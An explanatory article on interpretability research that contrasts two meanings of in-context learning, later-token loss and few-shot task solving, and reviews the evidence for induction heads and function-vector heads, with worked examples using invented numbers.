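# Two meanings of in-context learning: better prediction of later tokens, and solving tasks from examples

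## What are the two meanings of in-context learning, and how is each measured?

In-context learning is a language model's use of the text in its prompt to predict or perform better, with no change to its weights, the numbers set during training. A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token of a text, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Researchers use "in-context learning" to mean two different things. Some mean that a model predicts the later tokens of a document better than the earlier ones. Others mean that a model can solve a task from a few worked examples in its prompt. Each meaning has its own measure. The choice between them matters a good deal when interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside such models, ask whether induction heads drive in-context learning. Induction heads are small components of a model that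 repeat earlier sequences.

Suppose a model is given the opening of the first Harry Potter novel, which was not in its training data. When "Mr" first appears, the model has almost no earlier text to use, and many words could follow. Several hundred tokens later, the prompt contains the family's name many times, and the book's language, tense and tone are clear. If "Mr" appears again, "Dursley" is a good guess. Here, "learning from context" means only that the next token has become easier to predict, without anyone having set the model a task.

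A few-shot prompt gives examples of a task followed by a query, as in "hot → cold, tall → short, early →". The right answer is "late". The prompt contains no instruction to give opposites, so only the two pairs indicate the task. Without them, "morning" or the French word for "early" would be just as reasonable a continuation. Here, learning from context means that the pairs change what the model does with the query.

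### Loss at different positions

The later-token meaning rests on loss, the standard measure of how badly a model predicts. A model's loss on one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability p that it assigned to the token that actually came next:

loss = −ln p

Loss is measured in nats. If the model assigns the right token a probability of 1, the loss is 0; a probability of one half gives 0.69, and one tenth gives 2.30. Because the loss is logarithmic, a drop of 0.4 nats means the probability of the right token is about 1.5 times higher. When the loss is averaged over many tokens, that factor applies to the geometric mean of the probabilities.

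In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, on web pages and measured the loss in nats. They mainly reported the average loss over a context of 1,024 tokens, but they also plotted the loss at each position. For a model of a given size, loss fell roughly as a power law in position, so each doubling of the distance from the start cut the loss by about the same proportion. Larger models had lower loss at the end of the context. Their loss also fell faster over the first tokens, which Kaplan and colleagues took as a sign that larger models need less context to detect a pattern.

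The curve could come from the statistics of language, or from the model's architecture and training. The data certainly matter, since *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) reports a similar curve for language and for video, measured frame by frame, but not for images, where the loss is largest at the first pixels and near the centre. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) uses conditional entropy, which is the average loss that a perfect predictor would still have after reading the n preceding tokens. This entropy cannot rise as n grows, because extra text never makes the best possible guess worse on average. If the statistics of the text stay the same from start to end, even a perfect predictor would therefore have lower loss late in a document than early. Some of the fall in loss comes from the text itself, and its size will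 depend on which documents a researcher uses.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, reduced the curve to a single number by comparing the loss at two positions, the 50th token and the 500th. The 500th lies near the end of the 512-token texts they used. By the 50th, a text has usually shown its language and its type, though most of it is still to come. They describe the choice as somewhat arbitrary and report that other positions did not change their conclusions. Their name for the number was the "in-context learning score". Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, proposed "token-loss difference" instead, to keep it apart from few-shot ability. Write L₅₀ for the average loss at the 50th token over many documents, and L₅₀₀ for the average at the 500th. Then:

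token-loss difference = L₅₀ − L₅₀₀

When the score is the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th (L₅₀ − L₅₀₀), a higher value means that the model predicts later tokens better relative to earlier ones. Olsson and colleagues define the score as L₅₀₀ − L₅₀, which is negative for a model that makes good use of context. Elsewhere in the same paper, they describe it as L₅₀ − L₅₀₀ and report positive values. Yin and Steinhardt reversed the original order so that higher would mean better.

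Suppose a model has the following losses, in nats, on three documents (the numbers are invented):

| Document | Loss at token 50 | Loss at token 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| News report | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Manual | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Average | 3.2 | 2.8 |

The token-loss difference is 3.2 − 2.8 = 0.4 nats, which means that on (geometric) average the model put about 1.5 times as much probability on the right token at position 500 as at position 50. In the news report the loss is higher at position 500, which can easily happen if, for example, the 500th token is a rare surname and the 50th is the word "the". Loss varies so much between single tokens that the measure is informative only over a large sample, and both Olsson and colleagues and Yin and Steinhardt average over 10,000 texts.

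*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* defines a "differential loss", the change in loss when the model has one more token of context. Under the same assumption of steady statistics, the token-loss difference is the sum of 450 such changes with the sign reversed. The token-loss difference measures the total gain between the two positions, but it doesn't show where in the text the gain arose, and it leaves out whatever the model gained from the first 49 tokens.

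### Tasks from a few examples

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model GPT-3, is the source of the few-shot meaning. At the time, researchers usually adapted a model to a task by fine-tuning, which changes the weights through further training on thousands of labelled examples. Brown and colleagues left the weights unchanged and put the task into the prompt. In their zero-shot setting, the prompt contains only an instruction in ordinary language. The one-shot setting adds a single example, and the few-shot setting includes as many examples as fit in GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens, typically 10 to 100. On one of their simplest tasks, removing stray symbols from inside a word, performance improved with more examples and with the addition of a task description.

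Brown and colleagues defined in-context learning broadly enough that an instruction alone counted. They also left open whether a model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one from its training. Usage has since drifted. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, notes that practitioners often use the term when a model appears to learn a new task from the prompt. It also notes that its own definition differs from the formal one in another survey, although both derive from Brown and colleagues. The term now usually implies that the prompt contains examples. Yin and Steinhardt call the few-shot sense the most standard in the literature, and *When Context Sticks*, by Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026), defines in-context learning as learning tasks from a few demonstrations.

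To measure it, a researcher builds prompts that contain k pairs of inputs and outputs, (x₁, y₁) to (xₖ, yₖ), and then a query input x without its output. The researcher knows the right output y and checks whether the model produces it. Then:

few-shot accuracy = queries answered correctly ÷ all queries

Yin and Steinhardt set k to 10 and used 100 prompts for each of 19 language tasks. When the outputs are numbers, researchers can measure error instead of accuracy. For example, Rød and colleagues trained small transformers on pairs (x, f(x)), where f was a linear or quadratic function, and reported the mean squared error on the query.

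With k = 0, the same formula gives zero-shot accuracy, which is the natural baseline. Suppose a model receives 100 words with an instruction to give the opposite of each, and gets 20 right. With ten worked pairs in front of each query, it gets 65 right. Its few-shot accuracy is 65%, and the examples account for 45 percentage points of that.

The zero-shot baseline can account for most of a model's few-shot accuracy. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, Brown and colleagues report that GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% in the few-shot setting. The few-shot examples added only 6.9 points, so the 71.2% mostly reflects facts GPT-3 learned in training rather than learning from context. Subtracting the baseline is also an imperfect measure, because examples clarify the format as well as the task, and the gain combines both effects. Brown and colleagues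 point out that zero-shot prompts can be unfairly hard. For example, even a person asked for a table of world records in the 200-metre dash might not know which columns to include.

### "Macro" and "micro"

Olsson and colleagues describe few-shot learning of specific tasks as a "micro" perspective on in-context learning and loss at different positions as a "macro" one. They chose to study the macro perspective because it is more general. Loss by position covers every way a model adapts to a text, whether or not the text consists of repeated instances of a task, and the result does not depend on which tasks a researcher picks. However, they note that this measure does not isolate specific behaviours.

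The claim of generality has some support, because a few-shot prompt is itself a text with early and late tokens. Brown and colleagues also illustrate their account of training with ordinary sequences that contain repeated sub-tasks. A model that gets better at using examples should therefore have a somewhat lower loss late in such sequences. But the token-loss difference is an average over all kinds of documents, and lists of worked examples may be a small part of them, so a large change in few-shot ability could barely change L₅₀₀.

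Olsson and colleagues also remark that general loss correlates on average with performance on such tasks, and Brown and colleagues say much the same about loss and many language tasks. Both remarks are about how low the loss is, whereas the token-loss difference measures how far it falls between two positions. Suppose a model has average losses of 2.6 at token 50 and 2.2 at token 500. It predicts better at both positions than the model in the table above, so one would expect it to do better on tasks, but its token-loss difference is the same 0.4 nats. Even a strong correlation between loss and task performance therefore doesn't imply that the token-loss difference correlates with few-shot accuracy.

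Accuracy is also a coarser measure than loss. Suppose a model always gives its most probable answer, and examples raise the probability of the right answer from 0.1 to 0.3 while a wrong answer stays at 0.4. The loss on the right answer falls by about 1.1 nats, but accuracy does not change.

### How an induction head works

Induction heads are a kind of attention head, the part of a transformer that moves information from one position in the text to another. Each token has a vector, a list of numbers that the network's layers add to in turn. At each position, an attention head divides a total weight of 1 among the current token and the earlier ones. Giving weight to a token is called attending to it. To compute the weights, the head compares a "query" vector from the current token with a "key" vector from each of these tokens, and gives more weight to closer matches. It then takes information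 from the tokens it attends to and adds it to the current token's vector.

The standard way to find out what a head contributes is to ablate it, or switch it off, and measure what gets worse. Olsson and colleagues replace the head's output with zeros. Yin and Steinhardt replace it with the head's average output, which disturbs the rest of the network less.

In the text "Mr Dursley … Mr", a model needs two attention heads in different layers to predict "Dursley" after the second "Mr". This example treats "Dursley" as one token, although the models that Olsson and colleagues studied split the name into several.

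Before the second "Mr" appears, a head in an earlier layer, the previous-token head, attends from "Dursley" to the token just before it, "Mr", and adds information about that token to the vector of "Dursley". The vector now records, in effect, that "Dursley" came after "Mr".

At the second "Mr", the induction head in a later layer forms its query from the current token. Its keys contain what the previous-token head wrote, so the head compares the current token with the one that came before each earlier token. "Mr" came before "Dursley", so the head attends to "Dursley" rather than the earlier "Mr". This step is called prefix matching.

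The last step is copying. The induction head's output raises the score of the token it attends to, which makes "Dursley" a more probable continuation.

A standard transformer with one layer cannot have induction heads because the mechanism needs two heads, one in an earlier layer than the other. A single head computes its weights from only the current token and each candidate token. Nothing in the word "Dursley" indicates that "Mr" came before it, so an earlier head must have added that information. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of another method in GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, in which the earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on its position, and the induction head shifts that position forward by one.

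The same circuit works for any pair of tokens, unlike a memorised table of which words tend to follow which. A model may have learned in training that "Mr" often comes before "Smith", but the induction head promotes "Dursley" because that name followed "Mr" earlier in this text. It would do the same for two tokens that never appeared together in the training data.

For that reason, Olsson and colleagues define and score induction heads on random text, which is predictable only from its repetition, not from word frequencies or grammar. They generate 25 random tokens, repeat the sequence four times, and record where each head attends. The prefix-matching score is the average attention a head gives, from each repeated token, to the token that followed the same token earlier. For their version, the induction score, Yin and Steinhardt use 50 random tokens repeated once, average over 1,000 such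 sequences, and scale the result to lie between 0 and 1.

In the repeated three-token sequence "lamp seven river lamp seven river", an ideal induction head attends from the second "lamp" to the first "seven", from the second "seven" to the first "river", and from the second "river" to the second "lamp". If a head puts weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on those targets, its score is their average, 0.8. Scores vary continuously across real heads, so a researcher has to choose a cutoff. Yin and Steinhardt take the top 2% of heads in each model.

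The prefix-matching score covers only half of the definition of an induction head. It measures where a head attends, not how the head then changes the prediction, so Olsson and colleagues use a separate score for copying. In their models with more than 16 layers, a few heads had high prefix-matching scores but negative copying scores. A ranking by attention alone would include these heads, although they are not induction heads. Some high-scoring heads match several preceding tokens instead of one. Olsson and colleagues also conjecture that related circuits in large models follow a looser rule, in which a head finds a similar earlier token and promotes something similar to what followed that token. Heads with high prefix-matching scores appear within a short period early in training, called the phase change.

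### Tasks with an answer to copy, and tasks without

An induction head's possible contribution to few-shot accuracy depends on whether the answer is in the prompt. In an extractive task, the prompt contains the answer and the model can copy it. For example, the model might have to pick the animal from a list, as in "hammer, dog, apple → dog; horse, chair, plum → horse; spoon, grape, cow →", where the answer, "cow", is in the query itself. In an abstractive task, the model has to produce an answer that the prompt does not contain, like "late" in the prompt about opposites. Translation is also usually abstractive.

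Some extractive tasks fit the induction rule exactly. *Induction* (Demidov and Goswami, 2024) describes experiments by Singh and colleagues in which a small model receives labeled handwritten characters and then has to label a query character. The correct label is already in the context, so the model needs to match the query to the right earlier character and copy the label that followed it. The circuit that Singh and colleagues found divides into the parts described above, which pass the previous token forward, match, and copy.

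The animal task is also extractive, but literal induction does badly on it. The prompt ends with an arrow, and a head that matches only the arrow will promote the tokens that followed earlier arrows, "dog" and "horse", which are answers to other queries. Since both are animals, promoting them might still help a model that hasn't identified the task. To get "cow", however, some part of the model has to pick out the animal in the new list.

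Classification tasks are harder to categorize. If the examples label film reviews "positive" or "negative", the model can copy either word from the prompt, but it still has to judge the new review to choose between them.

On abstractive tasks, the literal rule helps only with the form of the answer. Given "hot → cold, tall → short, early →", it promotes "cold" and "short", the words that followed the earlier arrows. Predicting "late" requires some representation of how the words in each pair are related. The main candidates for supplying it are function-vector heads, which are attention heads whose output carries a compact representation of the task shown in the examples.

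## Why do induction heads look central when the measure is later-token loss?

Olsson and colleagues originally proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large transformers, where in-context learning meant token-loss difference. Their evidence, which they called "preliminary and indirect", came from 34 transformers, ranging from one-layer models to a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters. Some of the small models had only attention layers. The rest also had MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, as most language models do. MLP layers process the vector at each position separately, and their presence makes the contribution of any single head harder to trace.

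### A jump early in training

Token-loss difference jumped early in training, although most things about a language model improve gradually. Until about 2.5 billion training tokens, it stayed below 0.15 nats, so a model gave late tokens at most about 1.16 times the probability it gave early ones. By about 5 billion tokens, it had reached roughly 0.4 nats, or 1.5 times the probability, and it stayed near that value for the rest of training in both small and large models. According to Olsson and colleagues, over 75% of the final value formed in this window. For the large models, the window ended when training was perhaps 1 or 2% complete.

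Induction heads formed in the same window. The team computed prefix-matching scores for the heads in successive saved copies of each model, and high-scoring heads appeared abruptly as the token-loss difference rose. The change was large enough to show up as a bump in the ordinary training loss. That loss averages over so many tokens that learning a single skill, such as arithmetic, would barely change it.

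Olsson and colleagues also plotted how quickly loss fell at every token position, not only between the 50th and 500th tokens. Before the phase change, loss more or less stopped falling around token 50, so the model gained little from text beyond that point. After the phase change, loss kept falling well past token 50.

A change in the training schedule may cause two things to happen at the same time. In the small models, weight decay, a setting that pulls weights towards zero, changed at about 5 billion tokens. That was too late to cause the phase change, which the paper's notes on these models place at about 1 to 3 billion. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, stopped rising at 1.5 billion tokens, inside that range. But one-layer models went through the same schedule with the same data in the same order, and they did not develop induction heads or much token-loss difference.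 The jump also appeared in small models trained on a different dataset, which contained only books.

The timing is much less precise for large models. Olsson and colleagues had 200 snapshots of each small model but only 14 or 15 of each full-scale one, and the number of training steps doubled from one snapshot to the next. The paper gives 2,048 steps as 2.15 billion tokens, so for all but the two largest models, the next two snapshots come at about 4.3 and 8.6 billion. Only the first is between 2.5 and 5 billion. If induction heads had formed half a billion tokens before or after the token-loss difference rose, these snapshots could easily have missed the gap.

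### Changing the architecture

The one-layer models are a useful comparison but not a strong one, because they differ from deeper models in many ways besides lacking induction heads. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture so that a single layer could have induction heads.

The modified models, which Olsson and colleagues call "smeared key" models, build into every key the information that a previous-token head would normally supply. Each head has one extra trainable number, α, which sets how much of the previous token's key to mix into the current one:

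new kⱼ = s·kⱼ + (1 − s)·kⱼ₋₁, with s = σ(α)

kⱼ is the key at position j, and σ turns α into a number between 0 and 1. When s is close to 1, the head works as usual. When s is close to 0, the key at "Dursley" is almost entirely the key of "Mr", so the query from a second "Mr" will match it directly, and one head can do what normally takes two.

With this change, one-layer models went through the phase change and gained the token-loss difference they had lacked. Two-layer models went through it earlier than unmodified ones. Olsson and colleagues had predicted that if induction heads were only one of several major causes, part of the rise would come early and the rest at the usual time. The results fit the simpler prediction that the whole rise would move with the induction heads.

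The experiment still doesn't isolate induction, because smeared keys help any head that can use the identity of the preceding token, whether or not it copies anything. The models also had only one or two layers. The team interprets induction heads as the minimal mechanism for a large difference in token loss, and thinks larger models could well add other mechanisms.

### Removing heads

Ablation tests the heads of a finished model more directly. Olsson and colleagues ablated one head at a time in their small models, more than 50,000 times in total, at snapshots throughout training. For the results they rely on, they first ran each text through the model and recorded where every head attended. They then ran it again with one head's output set to zero and all the other heads forced to attend where they had before.

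Freezing attention in this way measures a head's effect on the content of later computations, but not its effect on where later heads attend. A previous-token head contributes to induction mostly by influencing where later heads attend, so it can look unimportant in these results even though the induction head needs it to form its attention pattern.

In the small attention-only models, almost all of the token-loss difference came from induction heads, from the start of the phase change to the end of training. The reasoning behind this result is fairly secure because these models are so simple. They give each possible next token a score, then convert the scores to probabilities. Apart from a rescaling, each score is the sum of one term from each head and one term from the current token. The current token's term cannot depend on earlier text, so any gain from context must come from the heads,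 and ablating a head subtracts its term from each score.

Removing most of the *other* heads increased the token-loss difference, so by this measure the damage improved in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues suggest that a model can often predict a token either from general knowledge of the language or from the earlier text. If an ablation weakens the general knowledge, the earlier text would help predict more tokens, and the gap between early and late loss would widen.

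The sum no longer holds in models with MLPs. Removing a head changes the input to every later MLP, which can disrupt an MLP's computation even if the head had no meaningful role in it. An MLP may also use two heads but work reasonably well with either, so removing one at a time makes both look dispensable. The results for these models are also less clear. In the four-layer model, no small group of heads stood out as clearly as in the others, and in the six-layer model, removing one induction head had the opposite effect from removing the rest. Olsson and colleagues conclude that induction heads are the primary mechanism in small attention-only models, but regard the ablations as only suggestive of this in small models with MLPs.

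Ablating a head removes everything it does, which may include more than induction. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, tested this in two-layer attention-only models, and Olsson and colleagues published his results alongside theirs. He replaced an induction head's attention with a simple rule: attend only to the first token of the text and to tokens that exact induction would pick out. The rule reversed about 65% of the increase in loss caused by removing the head. Letting the rule match two preceding tokens as well as one reversed another 10%. About a quarter of the head's effect on loss therefore came from attention that neither rule captured. He measured overall loss, so the same split may not apply to the token-loss difference, but the claim that induction heads account for almost all of that difference doesn't imply that literal induction does.

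### Which tokens improve

Olsson and colleagues compared the probabilities that models gave to each token in the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter novel at the start and end of the phase change. Most of the changes were for tokens that occur several times. For example, the models split "The Dursleys" into four tokens, the last of which is "leys". They predicted "leys" far better after the phase change because they could use the name's earlier appearance.

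Some predictions got worse after the phase change. The passage follows "Mrs" with "Dursley" twice before it introduces Mrs Potter. There, the models predicted "Dursley" again and gave "Potter" a lower probability than before. A head that promotes whatever followed the same token earlier would produce this mistake, but training that only improved a model's general knowledge of English would not.

The team acknowledge that one paragraph is only an anecdote, so they also took 10,000 tokens from different texts and recorded how each small model's losses on them changed over the phase change. They then checked whether ablating a head changed the same losses in the opposite direction. Ablating an induction head did, much like partly undoing the phase change. However, the six-layer attention-only model later developed a head that had a similar effect when removed but was not an induction head.

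### Why copying raises this measure

The Harry Potter passage suggests a simple account of the token-loss difference. Call a position induction-predictable if the correct token there is one that followed the same token earlier in the text. Let c(t) be the share of texts in which position t is induction-predictable. If a model's average loss is I on induction-predictable positions and R on the rest, its average loss at position t is:

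L(t) = c(t) · I + (1 − c(t)) · R

Near the beginning of a text, few tokens have an earlier copy to go by. Names, phrases and technical terms accumulate as the text goes on, so c(t) rises. Suppose it rises from 0.15 at token 50 to 0.35 at token 500, and that a model's loss is 1.0 nats on induction-predictable positions and 3.5 on the rest, wherever in the text they occur. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Then:

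L₅₀ = 0.15 × 1.0 + 0.85 × 3.5 = 3.125

L₅₀₀ = 0.35 × 1.0 + 0.65 × 3.5 = 2.625

token-loss difference = 3.125 − 2.625 = 0.5 nats

In this example, the model's loss falls only because the next token can be copied from earlier text more often at token 500 than at token 50. The model gets no better at copying or at predicting new tokens.

A second model cannot copy and has a loss of 3.5 on both kinds of position. Its average loss is 3.5 at token 50 and 3.5 at token 500, so its token-loss difference is 0. When I and R stay the same throughout the text, the token-loss difference is simply the rise in c multiplied by the advantage that copying gives:

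L₅₀ − L₅₀₀ = (c₅₀₀ − c₅₀) × (R − I) = 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5

Real models also use the text for more than copying, which can lower the loss on new tokens too. If the two losses are allowed to vary with position, the token-loss difference has three parts:

(c₅₀₀ − c₅₀)(R₅₀ − I₅₀) + c₅₀₀(I₅₀ − I₅₀₀) + (1 − c₅₀₀)(R₅₀ − R₅₀₀)

Only the first part is nonzero in the invented example. The second is positive if copying itself becomes more reliable, perhaps because a phrase that has occurred five times is a safer guide than one that has occurred once. The third includes everything the model learns from context about tokens it cannot copy. In real models, the second and third parts are unlikely to be zero. Even before the phase change, the models that Olsson and colleagues studied had some token-loss difference without any induction heads to produce it.

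Solving a task from examples can contribute to the third part, but on ordinary text the contribution will be tiny. Suppose that 0.5% of positions at token 500 resemble the end of a few-shot prompt, in that the text has given several examples of a task and the next token is an answer that cannot be copied. Suppose also that the examples reduce the loss there by 2 nats, which makes the right answer about 7.4 times as probable. They add:

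0.005 × 2 = 0.01 nats

That is a fiftieth of what copying added in the example. Few-shot positions would have to make up a quarter of all positions to add as much as copying, and they are far rarer than that in web pages or novels. A head that was solely responsible for solving few-shot tasks, and did nothing else, would therefore look almost irrelevant on this measure. An induction head helps wherever a name or phrase recurs, which happens constantly in most long texts.

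The same formula explains how damaging a model can raise its token-loss difference. Suppose an ablation spoils the first model's general knowledge, so that its loss on new tokens rises from 3.5 to 4.0 while its loss on copyable tokens stays at 1.0. Loss at token 50 rises to 3.55 and loss at token 500 to 2.95. The model now predicts worse at both positions, yet its token-loss difference rises from 0.5 to 0.6. This fits the odd result that Olsson and colleagues found when they removed heads other than induction heads. For the same reason, the mistake over "Mrs Potter" need not lower a model's token-loss difference. A habit of expecting repeats even where none comes makes new tokens harder to predict, and if it does so equally at all positions, it increases the difference.

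A researcher can design an artificial task in which every answer can be copied from the context. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, gave a two-layer attention-only model a list of labeled items and asked it for the label of one of them. For a simplified version of the model, they proved that training could change the weights in only 19 independent ways, under assumptions that include starting from zero weights. In practice, three of these grew large, together forming an induction head, and the loss dropped as they grew. When they allowed only these three to change, the loss fell in much the same way, but slightly sooner.

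*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh et al., 2024) found a similar pattern on sequences such as "A 0 B 1 A", where the answer is 0. Loss dropped suddenly to nearly zero as induction heads formed in the second layer. By the end of training, cutting the direct route from the first-layer heads to the output reduced accuracy only from 99.99% to 99.98%, although those heads had contributed directly earlier in training.

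In these two tasks, the formation of an induction head is enough to explain a sudden fall in loss. But both tasks leave out the third part of the formula, because the model never has to predict anything it could not copy, so they can't show how much of the jump on natural text came from copying.

### From small models to large ones

For each kind of model, Olsson and colleagues graded the evidence that induction heads contribute some of the token-loss difference and the evidence that they contribute most of it.

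| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads contribute most | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The "medium" rating for the second claim in large models rests on the co-occurrence in training. Olsson and colleagues rate the smeared-key experiment as weak evidence about large models, and they did not ablate their full-scale models. A larger model has more heads to remove, and each removal takes more compute to test, so they estimate that the total compute grows with roughly the 1.33rd power of the number of parameters. The remaining support is indirect. Large models show a jump of about the same size as small ones, and some of their induction heads also match patterns more abstract than literal repeats.

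The alternative that Olsson and colleagues find most compelling is that induction heads and the jump share a cause. During the phase change, a model may learn to make heads in one layer use the output of heads in another. Induction heads would be one result, but a large model could also form many other combinations, which together might account for more of the jump. Induction heads would then appear at the same time as the jump without causing most of it. The one-layer smeared-key model is evidence against this explanation in its own case, since it has no second layer to combine with, but it is little evidence about a model with 40 layers.

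The mechanism could also be different after the phase change. Loss at token 50 keeps falling throughout training, so the same 0.4-nat improvement at later tokens has to be made from a lower loss, when the easy gains may already be gone. For this reason, Olsson and colleagues consider their argument stronger for the phase change than for the end of training.

Yin and Steinhardt later ablated larger models, removing between 1 and 20% of the heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Heads with high induction scores often have fairly high function-vector scores too, so the researchers kept the top 2% of function-vector heads when removing induction heads, and kept the top 2% of induction heads when removing function-vector heads. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected token-loss difference more than removing function-vector heads did, though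 the gap narrowed as models grew.

Yin and Steinhardt's results for their smallest models are harder to reconcile with those of Olsson and colleagues. In models below 160 million parameters, removing either induction heads or function-vector heads did not clearly affect token-loss difference more than removing random heads did. Yet the smallest of these models has six layers and MLPs, much like the larger of the small models in which Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads made a strong causal contribution. The two teams used different training data and different kinds of ablation. Yin and Steinhardt also left in place any induction head that ranked high as a function-vector head, and in a model with only 48 heads, keeping one or two could matter a lot. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that all small models behave alike.

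The newest ablations show how the subtraction itself makes induction heads look more important. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compares a standard transformer with about 3 billion parameters to two variants that reuse layers. One starts shallow and duplicates its layers during training, and the other applies a block of layers twice. In all three models, removing induction heads reduced the token-loss difference more than removing function-vector heads did.

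But Kapl and colleagues also measured the damage at each position after removing 9% of the heads. The damage from removing induction heads grew steadily with position, while the damage from removing function-vector heads was greater near the start and roughly level after that. In the standard model, function-vector heads remained more important even for late tokens. Induction heads overtook them only in the two variants.

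In the standard model, function-vector heads matter more for predicting late tokens, and induction heads matter more for the token-loss difference. Both can be true because the difference doesn't change when removing heads raises the loss equally at both positions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that removing function-vector heads adds 0.30 nats of loss at both token 50 and token 500, while removing induction heads adds 0.05 at token 50 and 0.20 at token 500. Only removing the induction heads reduces the difference, by 0.15, even though removing the function-vector heads harms late-token prediction more. Kapl and colleagues warn that a change in loss at either position can change the difference. They trained each model only once, so some of the contrast between the three models may be due to chance.

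There is good evidence that induction heads produce most of the token-loss difference in small attention-only models, because ablation, the smeared-key experiment and the arithmetic of these models all support that conclusion. In large models, the ablations support only the claim that induction heads contribute to the difference, and contribute more than function-vector heads do. The claim that induction heads produce most of the difference in large models still depends on the timing of the phase change and on the assumption that large models work like small ones.

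## What do models use to solve tasks from examples?

A model cannot complete "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" by literal copying, because "Cairo" does not appear in the prompt. An induction head would promote "Athens" and "Beijing", which followed the earlier colons. A head that matches two preceding tokens would not help either, because "Egypt:" does not occur earlier in the prompt. The model has to work out the relation from the two pairs and apply it to Egypt, using a fact from its training.

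Researchers have proposed several mechanisms for solving tasks from examples. Some extend induction from matching exact tokens to matching meanings. In others, attention heads represent the task itself, and later layers produce the answer.

### Induction on meaning

Olsson and colleagues searched their 40-layer model for heads that follow the looser induction rule, which matches similar tokens as well as identical ones, and they described two. In the capitals prompt, "China" resembles "Egypt", so such a head would attend to "Beijing" and promote a similar token.

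The first head helps with translation. Olsson and colleagues gave the model the same sentence in English, then French, then German. As the model moved through a translation, the head attended to the word in an earlier version whose translation should come next. Because word order differs between the languages, its attention moved back and forth along the earlier sentence.

On repeated random tokens, the translation head had a prefix-matching score of 0.85, so it attended like an ordinary induction head. Its copying score was 0.20, compared with 0.89 for a head that repeats text word for word. Even when it attended to the right source word, it did not always directly raise the translation's score. Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers process its output further. The head may therefore find the word to translate without producing the translation.

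The second head sorts lines into categories. The researchers generated lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", in which the number depends on the types of the two words:

| | Animal | Fruit |
|---|---|---|
| Month | 0 | 1 |
| Colour | 2 | 3 |

The head attended mainly to earlier lines of the same category when predicting the number after a new colon. On a range of similar problems, about 65% of its attention went to correct positions, compared with the roughly 25% expected if it had attended evenly to the earlier numbers, given four equally likely categories. The head often skipped lines that shared a word with the new one but belonged to another category. This head, too, scored highly on random text, with 0.94 for prefix matching and 0.69 for copying.

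Olsson and colleagues use these heads to extend their claim from later-token loss towards few-shot tasks. In the second task, only the examples show what the numbers mean, much as in a few-shot prompt, yet the head that finds the right examples also meets the narrow definition of an induction head. They offer two explanations for how one head can do both. Literal copying may be a special case of a more general matching rule, or the head may always do the same thing but receive different inputs. If earlier layers give an English word and its French translation similar vectors, a head that matches vectors will also match translations.

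Two heads can make the claim plausible, but they cannot show how much of few-shot learning is due to induction heads. Olsson and colleagues also rate this argument as "plausibility". They chose the two heads as good examples and did not remove them to see whether the model got worse at either task. A head that puts 65% of its attention on the right lines could supply most of the answer, or very little of it if other heads have stronger effects on the output.

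Both tasks are also easier for a copying mechanism than the capitals prompt, because the right number appears in earlier lines and the word to translate appears in the earlier sentence. The earlier pairs in the capitals prompt contain neither "Egypt" nor "Cairo", only other countries and their capitals.

### Function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model represents that relation separately from any one answer. They first gave GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, many few-shot prompts about opposites and averaged the vectors it computed at layer 12 for the last token of each prompt. When they added this average to the model's computation on a new word with no examples, the model produced the word's opposite 24.3% of the time. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) independently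 studied a similar effect in other models.

Todd and colleagues then looked for the attention heads responsible. Their procedure, applied to the capitals task, goes as follows.

First, they run the model on 100 prompts, each with ten correct country–capital pairs, and average one head's output at the last token. The prompts use different countries, so the average mostly keeps what the prompts have in common.

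Next, they shuffle the answers within a prompt, as in "Greece: Beijing, China: Lima, Egypt:". The prompt still contains countries and capitals in the usual format, but the pairs no longer show how the two are related.

Finally, they run the model on the shuffled prompt while replacing the head's output with its average from the correct prompts, and measure how much more probable "Cairo" becomes:

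recovered probability = P(right answer, with the average inserted) − P(right answer, without it)

Each head's function-vector score is the mean of this quantity over all shuffled prompts and tasks. In symbols, where āₜ is the head's average output on correct prompts for task t, and y is the right answer to shuffled prompt p:

score = meanₜ meanₚ [ P(y | p, head output := āₜ) − P(y | p) ]

Suppose inserting a head's average raises the probability of the right answer from 0.20 to 0.26 on one task and from 0.30 to 0.32 on another. The head's score is the average of the two increases, 0.04, which would be high for a real head. The highest score was about 0.053 in GPT-J and about 0.037 in Llama 2 70B, a model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, so no single head restores much of the right answer's probability.

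The function vector for a task is the sum of the average outputs of the top-scoring heads:

vₜ = Σ āₜ, over the selected heads

For GPT-J, Todd and colleagues used 10 of its 448 heads. They added the vector at a layer about a third of the way through the model and tested it on two kinds of prompt, one with shuffled pairs and one with no examples at all. Averaged over six tasks, including capitals, opposites and translation into French, the model's accuracy was:

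| Model | No examples | No examples, vector added | Shuffled pairs | Shuffled pairs, vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
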